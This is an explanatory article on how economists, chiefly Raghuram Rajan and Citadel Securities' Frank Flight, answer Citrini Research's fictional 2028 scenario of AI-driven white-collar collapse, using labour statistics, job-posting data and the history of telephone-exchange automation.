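# Economists' Rebuttals to the Citrini Research Scenario of White-Collar Collapse

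## What the Citrini scenario says and how it is supposed to work

Citrini Research, an investment research firm that publishes a subscriber newsletter on Substack, released *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* on 22 February 2026. The fictional financial memo is dated 30 June 2028 and looks back on two years in which artificial intelligence (AI) took over much office work in the United States, consumer spending fell and unemployment climbed to 10.2%. The social media post that launched it drew 19 million views in a day, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street*. Economists began to respond within days, mainly disputing how fast firms would adopt AI and whether workers' lost pay would lower total spending.

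James van Geelen, the founder of Citrini Research, is a former Los Angeles paramedic with degrees in biology and psychology. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*, describes him as the top finance writer on Substack. The idea for the scenario came from Alap Shah, chief investment officer of Lotus Technology Management, a fund that bets on some shares rising and others falling. According to the acknowledgements, Shah is a co-author, but Citrini Research wrote this part of the series and Shah wrote the other two. One of Shah's parts proposes policies for workers displaced by AI, according to Hidden Forces' *Why History Can’t Prepare Us for What’s Coming*.

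Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) is subtitled "A Thought Exercise in Financial History, from the Future", and its preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". It aims to prepare readers for "left tail risks", which are unlikely but severe bad outcomes. A third-party summary of Odd Lots' *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026), a podcast episode from later that week, puts the probability at 10 to 15%. An economist who shows only that the scenario is unlikely therefore does not contradict the report. It is more useful to test whether each step would lead to the next. Shah, one of the report's authors, did treat a milder version as a real possibility. In an interview covered by Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026), he called for a tax on windfall gains from AI and described a case in which firms cut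 5% of white-collar workers within 18 months.

### From software contracts to layoffs

The chain starts with coding agents, AI programs that write and test software over many steps with little supervision. In the scenario, these improve sharply in late 2025, until a competent developer can reproduce the core of a mid-sized business software product in weeks. Prices fall even when customers don't replace the software they buy. A procurement manager at a large company tells a software vendor that he has been talking to OpenAI about replacing its product, and he gets a 30% discount instead of the usual 5% price rise. New competitors, who also write code cheaply, take customers from the established firms.

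Then the software firms' customers start cutting staff, which hurts the software firms a second time. Citrini Research gives the example of ServiceNow, a real company that sells workflow software by the seat (one licence per user). A customer that lays off 15% of its staff cancels 15% of its licences. In the fictional October of 2026, ServiceNow reports that growth in new contract value has slowed from 23% to 14%, lays off 15% of its own workforce and spends the savings on AI. Unlike Kodak and Blockbuster, which resisted the technology that ruined them, the most threatened firms in the scenario adopt AI fastest, because their share prices have already fallen by 40 to 60% and their boards want lower costs at once. Each firm's decision is sensible for that firm, and the same reasoning applies to any employer with a large office payroll.

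In Citrini Research's scenario, consumers also have AI agents on their phones by early 2027 that compare prices, cancel forgotten subscriptions and shop around for insurance without being asked. Many businesses earn their margin from customers who don't bother to do these things, and that margin disappears. Insurers lose the 15 to 20% of premiums that came from passive renewals. Commissions for home buyers' agents fall from between 2.5 and 3% to under 1% in large cities. Food delivery apps face dozens of rivals that pass 90 to 95% of the delivery fee to the driver, and AI shopping agents route payments to avoid the 2 to 3% fee on card transactions. This part of the scenario extends the damage from software to travel, insurance, property and payments. It fits a little awkwardly with the rest, because households that pay less for insurance and delivery have more to spend on other things, and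 the memo does not trace where that money goes.

Citrini Research concedes that the usual objection, that technology destroys jobs and then creates more, has been right for two centuries. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches, and the number of tellers rose for twenty years. Those new jobs needed people to do them, but in the scenario AI keeps improving at the tasks displaced workers would turn to. Some new occupations appear, such as AI safety researchers and infrastructure technicians, but for every new role AI makes dozens of old ones obsolete, and the new ones pay a fraction of the old wage.

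### The displacement spiral

Most of the displaced workers in the scenario take worse jobs. The memo's example is a senior product manager at the software company Salesforce who earned $180,000 a year with health insurance, loses her job, searches for six months and ends up driving for Uber for $45,000. A few hundred thousand people like her enter delivery, driving and other service work, and the extra supply of labour pushes down wages for those who were already there, even though AI has not directly affected their jobs.

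Spending then falls by more than the number of lost jobs would suggest, because the people who lose them were well paid. In the scenario, white-collar workers make up 50% of employment and account for about 75% of discretionary spending, the part of household spending that people can postpone or drop. Citrini Research also attributes more than half of all consumer spending to the top tenth of earners, and estimates that a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3 to 4%. But if white-collar workers account for 75% of discretionary spending, 2% of them, spending the average amount, account for 1.5% of it, so losing all their spending would cut the total by only 1.5%. To reach 3 or 4%, the job losers must be much richer than the typical office worker, or those still in work must cut back as well. Both happen in the scenario. Layoffs concentrate near the top of the income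 scale, and by February 2027 professionals who still have jobs are saving more because they expect to be next. High earners also use their savings to keep up appearances for two or three quarters, so the official figures show the damage late.

Companies that sell to consumers now have weaker sales. They protect their profits by replacing more staff with AI, those staff spend less in turn, and the process repeats. Citrini Research calls this the "human intelligence displacement spiral", here the displacement spiral for short, and describes it as a "negative feedback loop with no natural brake". (Negative means harmful here. An engineer would call a loop that feeds on itself positive.)

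The argument depends mostly on the claim that the downturn would lack the brake that ordinary recessions have. When builders put up too many houses, they stop building, interest rates fall, and cheaper loans eventually revive construction. Citrini Research argues that falling sales would not slow AI spending and layoffs in the same way, because firms pay for AI out of the wage bill. In its example, a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. Its AI budget has quadrupled, while its total costs have dropped from $105 million to $90 million. A firm in trouble therefore has more reason to buy AI, and in the scenario AI suppliers thrive while the rest of the economy shrinks. For the loop to keep running, AI must keep getting better and cheaper, firms must be able to replace people with it within months,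 and no other spending may make up for what the workers no longer spend.

### Ghost GDP and the national accounts

In the memo, the consumer economy weakens while output still looks healthy, and fictional commentators start using the term "Ghost GDP" for output that the national accounts record but that "never circulates through the real economy".

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. Statisticians measure production from two sides. Grimm (2007), in *The Statistical Discrepancy*, sets out the American version: GDP adds up all final spending plus the change in business inventories, and gross domestic income adds up all the incomes that arise in production. In principle the two totals are equal, because whatever a buyer pays for a product ends up as somebody's wage, profit, rent or interest, or as tax. (In practice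 they differ slightly, since statisticians build them from different records. That gap is the discrepancy of Grimm's title.) On the spending side the sum is

Y = C + I + G + (X − M)

where Y is output, C is consumption by households, I is investment, chiefly by firms, G is government purchases, X is exports and M is imports. Economists call total spending by households, firms, government and foreign buyers aggregate demand.

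Taken literally, Ghost GDP can't exist, because these accounts don't include output that nobody bought and that gave nobody an income. The only exception is unsold stock, which counts as investment by the firm that holds it. Pierre Yared, the acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, had something like this in mind when he told a reporter that the memo "violates some of the basic accounting in economics" (Claims Journal).

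One reading of the argument holds up, as the memo's own example shows. The company cuts its payroll by $30 million, spends $15 million of that on AI, and keeps the other $15 million as profit if its sales hold up. (Elsewhere in the memo, all the saved payroll goes into AI.) Workers lose $30 million, AI suppliers and shareholders gain the same amount, and total income doesn't change. But the labour share falls. This is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital such as buildings, machines and shares. Citrini Research puts it at 64% of American GDP in 1974 and 56% in 2024, and its scenario has it falling to 46% by 2028, a drop of ten points in four years after one of eight points in the previous fifty.

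Whether total spending falls depends on the propensity to consume, the share of an extra dollar of income that its recipient spends on consumption. Suppose the workers would have spent 90 cents of each dollar they lost and the new recipients spend 40 cents. Household consumption then falls by $15 million. Either other spending, such as investment in data centres, fills the gap, or firms sell less and output and income both fall. The accounts balance in both cases, so the identity alone is not enough to predict whether AI would bring a boom or a depression. Most of the later argument between economists about the displacement spiral is over whether other spending would fill this gap.

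### From lost pay to bad loans

By the middle of 2027 the fictional economy is in recession, but the banks and funds have not failed. The scenario then turns to private credit, the loans that investment funds make directly to companies. Citrini Research puts this market at under $1 trillion in 2015 and over $2.5 trillion by 2026, with a good share of it lent to software firms owned by private equity funds. Lenders had sized many of these loans assuming that the firms' customers would renew their subscriptions every year. When customers stop renewing, borrowers default. The largest default in the scenario is by the customer service software company Zendesk, whose $5 billion loan falls to 58 cents on the dollar.

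Investors in such funds commit their money for seven to ten years and cannot pull it out in a panic, which should keep losses of this kind contained. But according to the memo, much of the money came from life insurers that the large fund managers had bought, and so from ordinary households' annuities. In the scenario, regulators alarmed by the quality of the loans require insurers to hold more capital against them. This forces the insurers either to raise money or to sell assets in a market with almost no buyers. A stock market crash follows in November 2027.

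Mortgages come last in the scenario and matter most, since Americans owe about $13 trillion on their homes. The borrowers have excellent credit scores, made down payments of 20% and had solid incomes when they signed, whereas the 2008 mortgage crisis grew out of loans to people who could not afford them. "In 2028, the loans were good on day one", Citrini Research writes, but the incomes behind them later disappeared. In June 2028 home prices are down 11% over the year in San Francisco, 9% in Seattle and 8% in Austin. Arrears are rising in those cities but remain well below 2008 levels. Citrini Research says that a full mortgage crisis has not arrived but presents one as the next danger. It could deepen the fall in share prices from 38% to about 57%, the size of the fall in the 2008 crisis.

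The government does little to stop this. Washington raises most of its revenue from taxes on wages, so federal receipts are running 12% below official projections just as more people need help. The central bank can ease the financial strain by cutting interest rates and buying bonds, but by the memo's logic this does nothing about the cause, because cheap credit does not make an office worker cheaper than an AI agent. Congress is still arguing over two bills, one to pay displaced workers directly and one to give the public a claim on the returns from AI.

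### The timeline, and what 10.2% implies

The scenario puts dates on most of its events, and the order matters for anyone who wants to check it.

| Date in the scenario | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | First wave of layoffs due to AI; profits and share prices rise |
| October 2026 | S&P 500 share index peaks near 8,000; job openings fall below 5.5 million, 15% down on the year |
| Early 2027 | AI agents handle everyday purchases for consumers |
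| Second quarter of 2027 | Recession, after two consecutive quarters of falling real GDP |
| Third quarter of 2027 | New claims for unemployment benefit reach 487,000; loans to software firms begin to default |
| November 2027 | Stock market crash |
| June 2028 | Unemployment at 10.2%; S&P 500 down 38% from its peak |

In the scenario, nominal GDP (output at current prices) grows at annual rates in the middle to high single digits throughout the boom of 2026, and productivity rises faster than at any time since the 1950s. Real GDP, which strips out price changes, does not turn down until 2027, and unemployment does not jump in 2026. Strong growth and stable unemployment at the end of 2026 would therefore not be evidence against the scenario. Job openings, hiring and wages are better early tests because in the scenario all three weaken before the end of that year.

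*The Employment Situation* (2026), from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, puts the American labour force at 171.9 million people in January 2026, of whom 164.5 million were employed and 7.4 million, or 4.28%, were unemployed. If the labour force stayed the same size, the scenario's unemployment rate of 10.2% would mean 17.5 million unemployed, an increase of about 10.2 million. If half of all workers held white-collar jobs, as Citrini Research assumes, about 12% of those jobs would disappear even if all the losses were white-collar.

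The assumption that half of all jobs are white-collar is reasonable. Management and professional occupations made up 44% of employment in the same data, or 63% with sales and office jobs included. The loss comes to one white-collar job in seven under the narrow definition and one in ten under the broad one. Shah's 5% loss would be about 4.1 million jobs and, on the same assumptions, would raise unemployment to 6.7%.

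One in eight is a rough estimate of the share of office jobs lost in the scenario. It leaves out office workers who found other work, such as the product manager who drives for Uber, and it includes some waiters and shop staff who lost their jobs when customers stopped coming. Still, one in eight is far less than most white-collar jobs, so an economist who believes that AI will leave seven in eight office workers in their jobs has not ruled the scenario out.

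The fall in the labour share, from 56% to 46%, is the more extreme number. Losing 10.2 million jobs would cut employment by about 6%. If the people who lost them earned average pay and output stayed the same, the labour share would fall to about 52.5%, or to 49% if they earned twice the average. Reaching 46% takes an 18% fall in labour income relative to output, so the scenario also needs large pay cuts for people who keep working or find new work, or output that grows while wages do not. The memo's numbers are therefore consistent only if millions of people take pay cuts like the product manager's, from $180,000 to $45,000, or if wages fall broadly.

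### The market reaction of 23 February

The memo came out on a Sunday. The next day the S&P 500 fell 1%, the Nasdaq 1.1% and the Dow Jones Industrial Average 821 points, or 1.7%. Software shares lost 3.82%. In *With his tariff plan in tatters, Trump vows ‘to do absolutely terrible things’*, Edwards (2026) attributes that loss largely to the memo. IBM fell 13.15%. American Express, which the memo names as the card company with the most to lose, fell 7.2%. *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (Trading Economics, 2026) links that drop to the warning of mass unemployment.

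Other news may also have moved the market. The Supreme Court had struck down President Trump's main tariffs on Friday, and on Saturday he announced a 15% replacement tariff. Choe (2026), in *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs and investors dump potential AI losers*, attributes the day's losses to those tariffs and to fears of AI competition that had been hitting particular companies for weeks, and does not mention the memo. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had also just released new tools, including one that scans code for security flaws, and shares in the security firm CrowdStrike fell 9.8%. Trading Economics attributes IBM's fall to Anthropic's coding tools too, which weakens the case that the memo caused the day's most dramatic drop. Edwards quotes the *Financial Times*, which described an expensive market "looking for an excuse to fall".

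No one knows how much of the drop the memo caused, because the tariff news and the AI news reached investors on the same morning. American Express is probably the best evidence that the memo had an effect, because the memo gave a specific reason to sell the stock. The Nasdaq rose 1.1% that Tuesday, which Claims Journal attributed partly to Anthropic's announcement that it planned partnerships with existing businesses.

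## Raghuram Rajan: adoption will be slow, but who owns AI matters

Raghuram Rajan teaches finance at the University of Chicago and is a former governor of India's central bank and chief economist of the International Monetary Fund. In March 2026 he published a column on the scenario through Project Syndicate, with contributions from Akhil Rajan, a law student at Yale. Chicago Booth Review also ran it, as *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?* He argues that firms will adopt AI more slowly than the scenario requires, but that the outcome could be worse than Citrini Research imagined if a few companies control the technology. The Free Press Journal (2026) led its report with the reassuring part of his argument, that fears for white-collar jobs may be overstated.

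### Why adoption might be slow

Rajan largely concedes the scenario's first step, since he names software as one of the few sectors where AI may spread quickly. In other sectors he expects adoption frictions, the economists' term for the costs, habits, rules and organisational obstacles that delay the use of a technology that already works. As an example, he writes that automatic telephone exchanges were possible in the 1920s, but that the last human operator in the United States kept her job until the 1980s.

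He also thinks established firms have an advantage over newcomers. Customers want to know that a service will work every time, and good software alone can't assure them of that. It also takes procedures and an organisation, which an established firm has even when its technology is out of date. If newcomers win anyway, cheaper and more productive services may create openings for people as well as for more AI, as the internet did for influencers.

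The point about established firms is weaker than it looks, because what protects a company doesn't necessarily protect its workers. In the scenario, office workers lose their jobs mainly because their own employers buy AI to cut costs, and a bank can halve its back office this way while keeping all its customers.

Two months later, Rajan (2026) addressed this problem more directly in *A Cold Shower for the AI Mania*. He wrote that corporate use of AI was by then "exploding" in software development and customer support, but that most large businesses were still experimenting and had not handed over any process from end to end. Many first had to put their old data in order and rebuild their operations. They also worried about data security and about AI errors that could destroy a brand. He expected a shortage of computing power to add to the delay, since reorganising around AI is a serious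 risk for a firm that cannot count on access at a reasonable price.

In the same column he suggests that even firms that want to adopt AI may hesitate to lay off staff they no longer need "outside of a recession", because they fear a political or social backlash. In the scenario, however, a recession begins in the second quarter of 2027, which would remove this restraint. Firms that had kept unneeded staff for two years could then let them all go within a few months. The hesitation would therefore delay the layoffs, but it could also concentrate them when the economy was already weak.

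Rajan had made the general argument in February, in the week of the market fall, when Bloomberg Television interviewed him about India's software exporters. "The fastest users of technology are the people creating the technology", he said, according to Business Today, adding that they don't see how much longer everyone else takes. This is a plausible reason why people close to AI might get the timing wrong, but it doesn't show by how much. Citadel Securities tried to settle that with adoption data. Some of Rajan's optimism also doesn't extend to American office workers, because it rested on Indian consultants costing about a fifth as much as Western ones and being able to use the same AI tools.

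Rajan also answers a stronger claim than the one Citrini Research made. In his summary, AI "ends most white-collar employment by 2028". By the memo's count of white-collar workers, that would be at least 41 million jobs. If none of those people found other work, unemployment would be around 28%, rather than the memo's 10.2%. Both descriptions can hold only if some 31 million office workers have moved into other jobs or stopped looking, but in the memo only a few hundred thousand take up service work.

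Frictions could easily keep AI from taking most office jobs in the 28 months between the memo's publication and its fictional date, but the scenario requires AI to take only about one in eight of them.

### How long AT&T took to replace its operators

The delay in automating telephone exchanges was even longer than Rajan suggests. The economists James Feigenbaum of Boston University and Daniel Gross of Duke University trace it in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2021). Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented the automatic exchange in 1889, allegedly because the local operator was sending his calls to her husband, a competitor. AT&T, which provided most American telephone service, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. It replaced its last local operators, on Santa Catalina Island off California, in June 1978, nearly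 59 years after it began and 89 years after the invention. Rajan's date in the 1980s may refer to one of the independent companies, which these dates don't cover.

The last operator is a poor measure of speed, because Catalina had only about 2,000 inhabitants. By 1930, 32% of the telephones in AT&T's system had dials, and by 1940 the figure was 60%, so about half the network changed over within twenty years. The average pace in the 1920s was about three percentage points a year. At that rate, converting one telephone in eight would take about four years. Eliminating one operator's job in eight would take longer, because automatic exchanges still needed operators for long-distance calls, directory enquiries and emergencies. The scenario allows 28 months. AT&T's record therefore suggests that the memo's timetable is too fast by a factor of two or three, a much smaller gap than the sixty years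 in Rajan's example implies.

Part of the thirty-year delay before 1919 was due to the machines' shortcomings rather than friction. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it saved little and gave no better service than human operators. The machines took about another decade to match operators on speed and accuracy. In 1917 the company's engineers recommended them for large cities, where they expected the machines to reduce the number of operators needed by 70 to 80%.

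But Feigenbaum and Gross argue that better machines were not enough, because so much else at AT&T depended on the operators. Operators timed calls, wrote the tickets used for billing, and helped callers who did not know how to reach someone. Callers in big cities asked for an exchange by name and then gave a four-digit number. They could not dial the name on a telephone that had only digits, so AT&T added letters to let them dial the start of it. The company also had to hand out new telephones and directories, rewire its exchanges, get regulators to approve new prices, and teach the public to dial with demonstrations, newspaper notices and short cinema films.

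They use a small model to explain why a firm in this position may not automate even when a machine is cheaper than a person. The firm carries out several activities. Each one involves a task of its own and a task that all the activities share, as call switching was at AT&T. Each activity has a basic cost of 1. Automating either task saves α/2, and using the same method for both, whether people or machines, saves β, because the two then fit together. The cost of an activity is

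- 1 − β if people do both tasks,
- 1 − α/2 if the firm automates only the shared task,
- 1 − α − β if it automates both.

If α = 0.2 and β = 0.15, for example, the cost is 0.85 when people do everything. Automating only the shared task raises it to 0.90, even though the machine does that task more cheaply, because the task no longer fits with the work around it. Automating everything lowers the cost to 0.65, but the firm then has to pay for equipment for every task and may not sell enough to earn that back. In general, automating only the shared task cannot save money when β is greater than α/2.

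This is a good account of why a technology can work and still go unused, and it probably describes many offices that have bought AI tools and changed little else. But it is not very reassuring, because such a firm can wait for years and then change everything at once when the machines improve enough.

Feigenbaum and Gross expect the same of their model, in which the whole production system tends to change once the technology is good enough.

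The slow spread after 1919 had more to do with the size of towns. A network of Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so 45,000 subscribers can make more than a billion. The cost of connecting calls by hand and the saving from using a machine both grow roughly with the square of the network's size. By 1940, 98% of the fifty largest cities in the study had at least some dial service, but only 7% of those below the top five hundred did. This reason for delay probably doesn't apply to AI, because a small firm can rent AI by the month and does not have to build an exchange.

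AT&T also had few rivals, while the software companies in Citrini Research's scenario adopt AI because competitors are ruining them. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that monopoly explains the delay. Regulators let AT&T raise its prices to cover new equipment, which gave it a reason to automate, and Britain and Australia took about as long (1912 to 1976 and 1912 to 1991). But both countries had state-run telephone services, so neither shows what competition would have done.

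AT&T's installations slowed in the 1930s, when the Depression cut its investment. In the scenario's displacement spiral, weak sales instead push firms to automate faster. The difference may be that an exchange required two or three years of preparation and a lot of money up front, whereas the memo's companies pay for AI out of the wages they save. If firms need an expensive reorganisation before they can use AI well, a slump could slow adoption too, which would weaken the spiral.

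### What happened to the operators

Rajan uses the history of the telephone only as evidence about the speed of adoption. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used census records from the same history to examine whether people whose jobs disappeared found others.

In 1920 about 4% of young, white, American-born working women were telephone operators. Some 40% of operators left each year, so perhaps 15% of the women born around 1900 did the job at some point. The change was slow nationally but abrupt in each town. Engineers cut the wires to the old switchboard and connected the new equipment in a few minutes, and the number of young operators fell by 50 to 80%. The date varied a lot between similar towns. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, in 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross could therefore compare towns that had switched with towns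 that had not.

Following individual women was harder because most changed their surnames when they married. The two economists used family trees that amateur genealogists had put online to trace about 27,000 operators from one census to the next. They compared these operators with working women of similar age and family situation from the same neighbourhood, and with operators in towns that still had switchboards.

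Operators already in the job did badly. Ten years later, those over 25 at the start were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working than their counterparts elsewhere. Operators of all ages who were still working were more likely to have changed careers, and their occupations typically paid about 5% less. A 1933 government survey covered 78 women who lost their jobs in two cities. A year later, the telephone company had taken back 18 and another 33 had found work in other industries, but many had spent time unemployed and earned less than before.

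Women who came of age after the change did much better. The share of young women in work did not fall, although the share working as operators dropped by 0.66 percentage points. Among those with jobs, more became typists and secretaries, and more worked in restaurants, which paid less. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before, which Feigenbaum and Gross read as a sign that employers found new uses for workers who had become available. (Whether AI will leave room for new occupations in the same way is a larger argument, which Bank of America's analysts took up.)

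The result for younger women is less certain than it sounds. The estimated change in their employment is 0.03 points, with a standard error of 0.43, so the 95% range runs from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of about 0.9. That range includes the 0.66-point fall that would have occurred if no new jobs had replaced the lost ones. Growth in other occupations makes full replacement more likely, but the study can't rule out a partial loss, or a change in wages of up to 10% in either direction.

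The most important finding for the scenario is that in the towns where the Depression was worst in the early 1930s, employment of young women did fall after the telephone company automated. Other employers made up for the lost jobs only where customers were still spending. There were too few telephone operators to cause a national slump themselves, but the memo's displaced workers could cause one if Citrini Research is right that 10 million more people would be unemployed and that many of them would be big spenders. They would then be looking for work in conditions like those of the worst-hit towns, partly because of their own lost pay.

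The age pattern also makes the telephone example less reassuring. A mid-career product manager has more in common with the operators over 25 than with the school-leavers who became secretaries instead. The slow adoption Rajan expects would help mainly if it gave people time to retire or to choose a different career at the outset.

### Expensive AI and cheap AI

Rajan calls the scenario too pessimistic, but he also writes that in some ways it is "not pessimistic enough". The result depends on how good AI gets and how soon, how quickly firms adopt it, who profits and how society reacts. He considers two possible markets for AI.

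In the concentrated market, a few platforms (he mentions Anthropic and Meta as possible examples) pull far enough ahead to keep charging high prices. Other firms pay because AI makes them more productive and lets them cut office workers. The profits go to the platforms' shareholders and employees, but the employees are few because AI replaces workers there too. In the competitive market, the leading models are so similar that no company dominates and AI stays cheap.

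Rajan gives no figures, but the memo's example of a company that cuts its payroll from $100 million to $70 million illustrates the difference. A dominant supplier could raise the AI bill from $5 million to as much as $35 million before the company would do better to hire its staff back. At that price the company's total costs are still $105 million, so it has no savings to pass on to customers, and the $30 million its workers lost has all gone to the supplier. If competition between suppliers instead holds the AI bill to $7 million, the company's costs fall to $77 million. If it also has competitors that save just as much, a good part of the $28 million saved will reach customers as lower prices.

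Displaced workers fare very differently in the two markets. When AI is expensive, they first look for jobs in neighbouring industries where they can still use their skills. If there are too few of those, they compete for work as gardeners, waiters and shop assistants, which lowers wages in those jobs. Machinists, plumbers and masons are safe for longer, until robots improve, but they too face more competition as office workers retrain. Rajan's account closely resembles the memo's story of the product manager who ends up driving for Uber, but unlike Citrini Research, he ties the outcome to the price of AI.

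When AI is cheap, Rajan writes, the blow to office jobs "may still be devastating", but firms that spend little on AI can cut prices, sell more and expand, which creates jobs elsewhere. Lower prices also help people who have lost their jobs stretch their savings.

The weak step in Rajan's argument is from lower prices to new jobs. Lower prices create jobs only if customers spend what they save on things that take people to produce. If AI can do the additional work too, output grows but employment may not. This is why Citrini Research thinks AI differs from earlier technologies, and Rajan does not really answer that objection. His argument is more convincing on the cost of living, because lower prices help a worker who has to take a lower wage.

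The memo combines features of both markets. Cheap AI lets new competitors undercut software firms, insurers and delivery apps, so prices fall as in Rajan's competitive market. But AI suppliers prosper while the rest of the economy shrinks and the labour share drops by ten points, which fits a concentrated market. Citrini Research could defend this combination, because a supplier can charge less for each task and still earn more if firms hand over enough tasks.

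Rajan thinks current trends favour the competitive market. In May he pointed out that no model had gained a lasting lead. AI companies were spending enormous sums to be first to build a model that improves itself, but he expected rivals to catch up with any such model, partly by hiring away the people who had made it. He allowed that the market could become less competitive if the leading companies each won over a different kind of customer, merged or colluded.

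### Whom to tax and whom to pay

Rajan writes that governments could also push the market towards competition by regulating the price of AI or by refusing to protect its makers from companies that copy their models. He expects the makers to lobby hard against this and to argue that clumsy rules would reduce efficiency and help rival countries, and he thinks they would be partly right. But he believes politicians would still face strong pressure to act if job losses were widespread.

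If prices stay high, the state can tax the AI companies, their employees and their shareholders and use the money to compensate people who have lost out. Rajan doubts this would be simple, because someone would have to decide which profits are abnormally high and come from AI. Governments have found it hard to help workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade, and they would face the same problem with AI. Officials would need to distinguish workers replaced by AI from those who lost their jobs because their employer had a bad year or because they performed poorly.

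He therefore expects pressure for generous unemployment benefits whatever the cause of the unemployment, which could be a first step towards a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. As long as many jobs still need people, employers would have to offer more than the benefit to fill them. In the memo, the former product manager drives for $45,000 a year. If she could draw $50,000 in benefits, no one could hire her as a driver at that wage, and some employers would create fewer jobs. This problem arises only when unemployment is large but not universal, because if AI did all the work, it would not matter whether benefits discouraged people from taking jobs.

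Rajan does not discuss how higher benefits work in a slump. Employers then have few vacancies to fill, so the benefits discourage less hiring than in good times, and people who receive them keep spending. If the displacement spiral is a real danger, that spending is valuable because it counters the fall in sales that drives the spiral. His warning applies better to an economy where AI has displaced many people but customers are still buying.

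Rajan also sees a route to a financial crisis through the debts of the AI companies themselves, whereas the Citrini Research memo has the trouble start with loans to software firms and spread towards mortgages. He argues that if an AI company reached a near-monopoly, governments would almost certainly act in ways that cut its profits, and he asks how it would then repay its debts.

Rajan's best hope is a "Goldilocks scenario" in which AI would spread slowly enough for workers to learn to use it in their jobs before it replaces them, and the industry would be competitive enough for the gains to reach the public. Both conditions are bad for lenders, because slow adoption delays the AI companies' revenue and competition keeps their prices down. In May he acknowledged that a more careful rollout would give firms and workers time to adjust, but that quick, exceptional profits might never come,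 and companies that had borrowed in expectation of them would still have to make their payments.

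## Citadel Securities: adoption data and the cost of computing

Rajan argued for slow adoption mostly from history. Frank Flight, who writes about the economy for Citadel Securities, had already looked for signs of displacement in current data. Citadel Securities (2026) published his note, *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*, on 24 February, two days after the memo. Flight argues that AI is spreading too gradually to threaten many jobs soon, and that the cost of computing limits how much work firms can give it.

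Citadel Securities is a market maker, a trading firm that stands ready to buy and sell securities and earns money on the difference in price. Fortune (2026) reported that the note "systematically debunks" the scenario, but the note's small print describes it as material for professional clients that does not constitute investment research. The firm trades in the markets the memo had just unsettled, so it has a commercial interest in what investors believe about AI. Flight's figures are therefore worth checking, and most of them are public. He had already told clients on 5 January, before the memo existed, that most investors were probably too gloomy about AI and jobs (*Verif-AI-ng the Macro Consensus*, 2026).

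### Job postings for software engineers

Flight first cites January's unemployment rate of 4.28%, which came too early to test the scenario. His second figure, an 11% year-over-year rise in job postings for software engineers, is more relevant because the memo's chain of events begins in software.

The postings come from the job site Indeed, and the 11% depends heavily on the date. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the site's research arm, reported a rise of only 0.8% in the year to 23 January, a month earlier. Both figures can be right. Indeed sets its index of postings at 100 for February 2020. According to FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*, a series from the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, the index stood at 66.0 on 7 February 2025 and was falling by about 0.13 points a day. If it kept falling at that pace, it was near 64 by 24 February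 2025. A year later it was 70.9, or 11% higher. So more than half of the jump from 0.8% to 11% probably came from the fall in the index a year earlier.

Software job postings were also recovering from a very low level. In late February they were still 29% below their pre-pandemic level, while postings for all jobs had been 4.4% above theirs in January. The software index had edged up to 72.1 by 1 May, the latest exact value from FRED. According to Poleg's *Software development job postings vs. all jobs*, software was still much weaker than the overall market in mid-August.

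The job postings index also counts only advertisements, so it doesn't show how many people have lost their jobs. A company that dismisses a thousand engineers and advertises for fifty with different skills still adds to the index.

Flight returned to the subject on 30 April in *The Economics of Intelligence* (2026). By then, software postings had risen 18% from their turning point in May 2025. He also addressed the possibility, raised as an objection to his February argument, that firms might be hiring engineers to install the AI that would later replace everyone else. If so, postings should not be rising in other occupations whose work AI can do. But over the same period they rose 9% in customer service, 9% in banking and finance and 18% in accountancy, while postings for all jobs fell 4%. Postings in law did no better than the average for all jobs.

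This is better evidence than the software figure, because customer service agents and accountants don't usually install AI. Its weakness is that Flight measures from when software postings began to recover. Indeed Hiring Lab compared May 2022, the labour market's peak, with May 2026 and found that postings had fallen further in occupations more exposed to AI. That decline began before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so AI can't have started it. Together, the figures make large-scale displacement by the spring of 2026 unlikely, but they are weak evidence that AI is increasing demand for these workers.

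Flight thinks it is, because of the Jevons paradox. In nineteenth-century England, more efficient steam engines increased coal use because steam power became cheap enough for many new uses. Suppose AI lets an engineer write twice as much software. Firms then need more engineers only if they want more than twice as much software. If they want 50% more, they need a quarter fewer engineers. Flight doesn't measure how much more software firms want. And as with Rajan's argument about lower prices, the extra demand creates jobs only if AI can't do the extra work.

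He also used software to classify 9,646 transcripts of S&P 500 earnings calls. When executives linked AI to their workforce, they described it as a complement, which makes workers more productive, in 43% of cases, as a substitute in 5%, and neutrally in 51%. Executives have reasons not to tell their staff and the press that they plan to replace people, so the 5% may be too low. Flight reads the calls as a sign of stability, but mentions of hiring and talent fell from 42% of calls to 35%. Mentions of layoffs and other cuts also fell, from 21% in early 2023 to 13% in late 2025. This looks more like companies hiring and firing less than like AI increasing their demand for workers.

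### How much people use AI at work

For his third measure, Flight used the Real-Time Population Survey, in which the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming regularly question a representative sample of Americans aged 18 to 64. He reasoned that if AI were about to displace workers, the share who use it daily for work would be climbing steeply. He found that share "unexpectedly stable". It had started low, at 9% of workers in late 2024, according to *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024).

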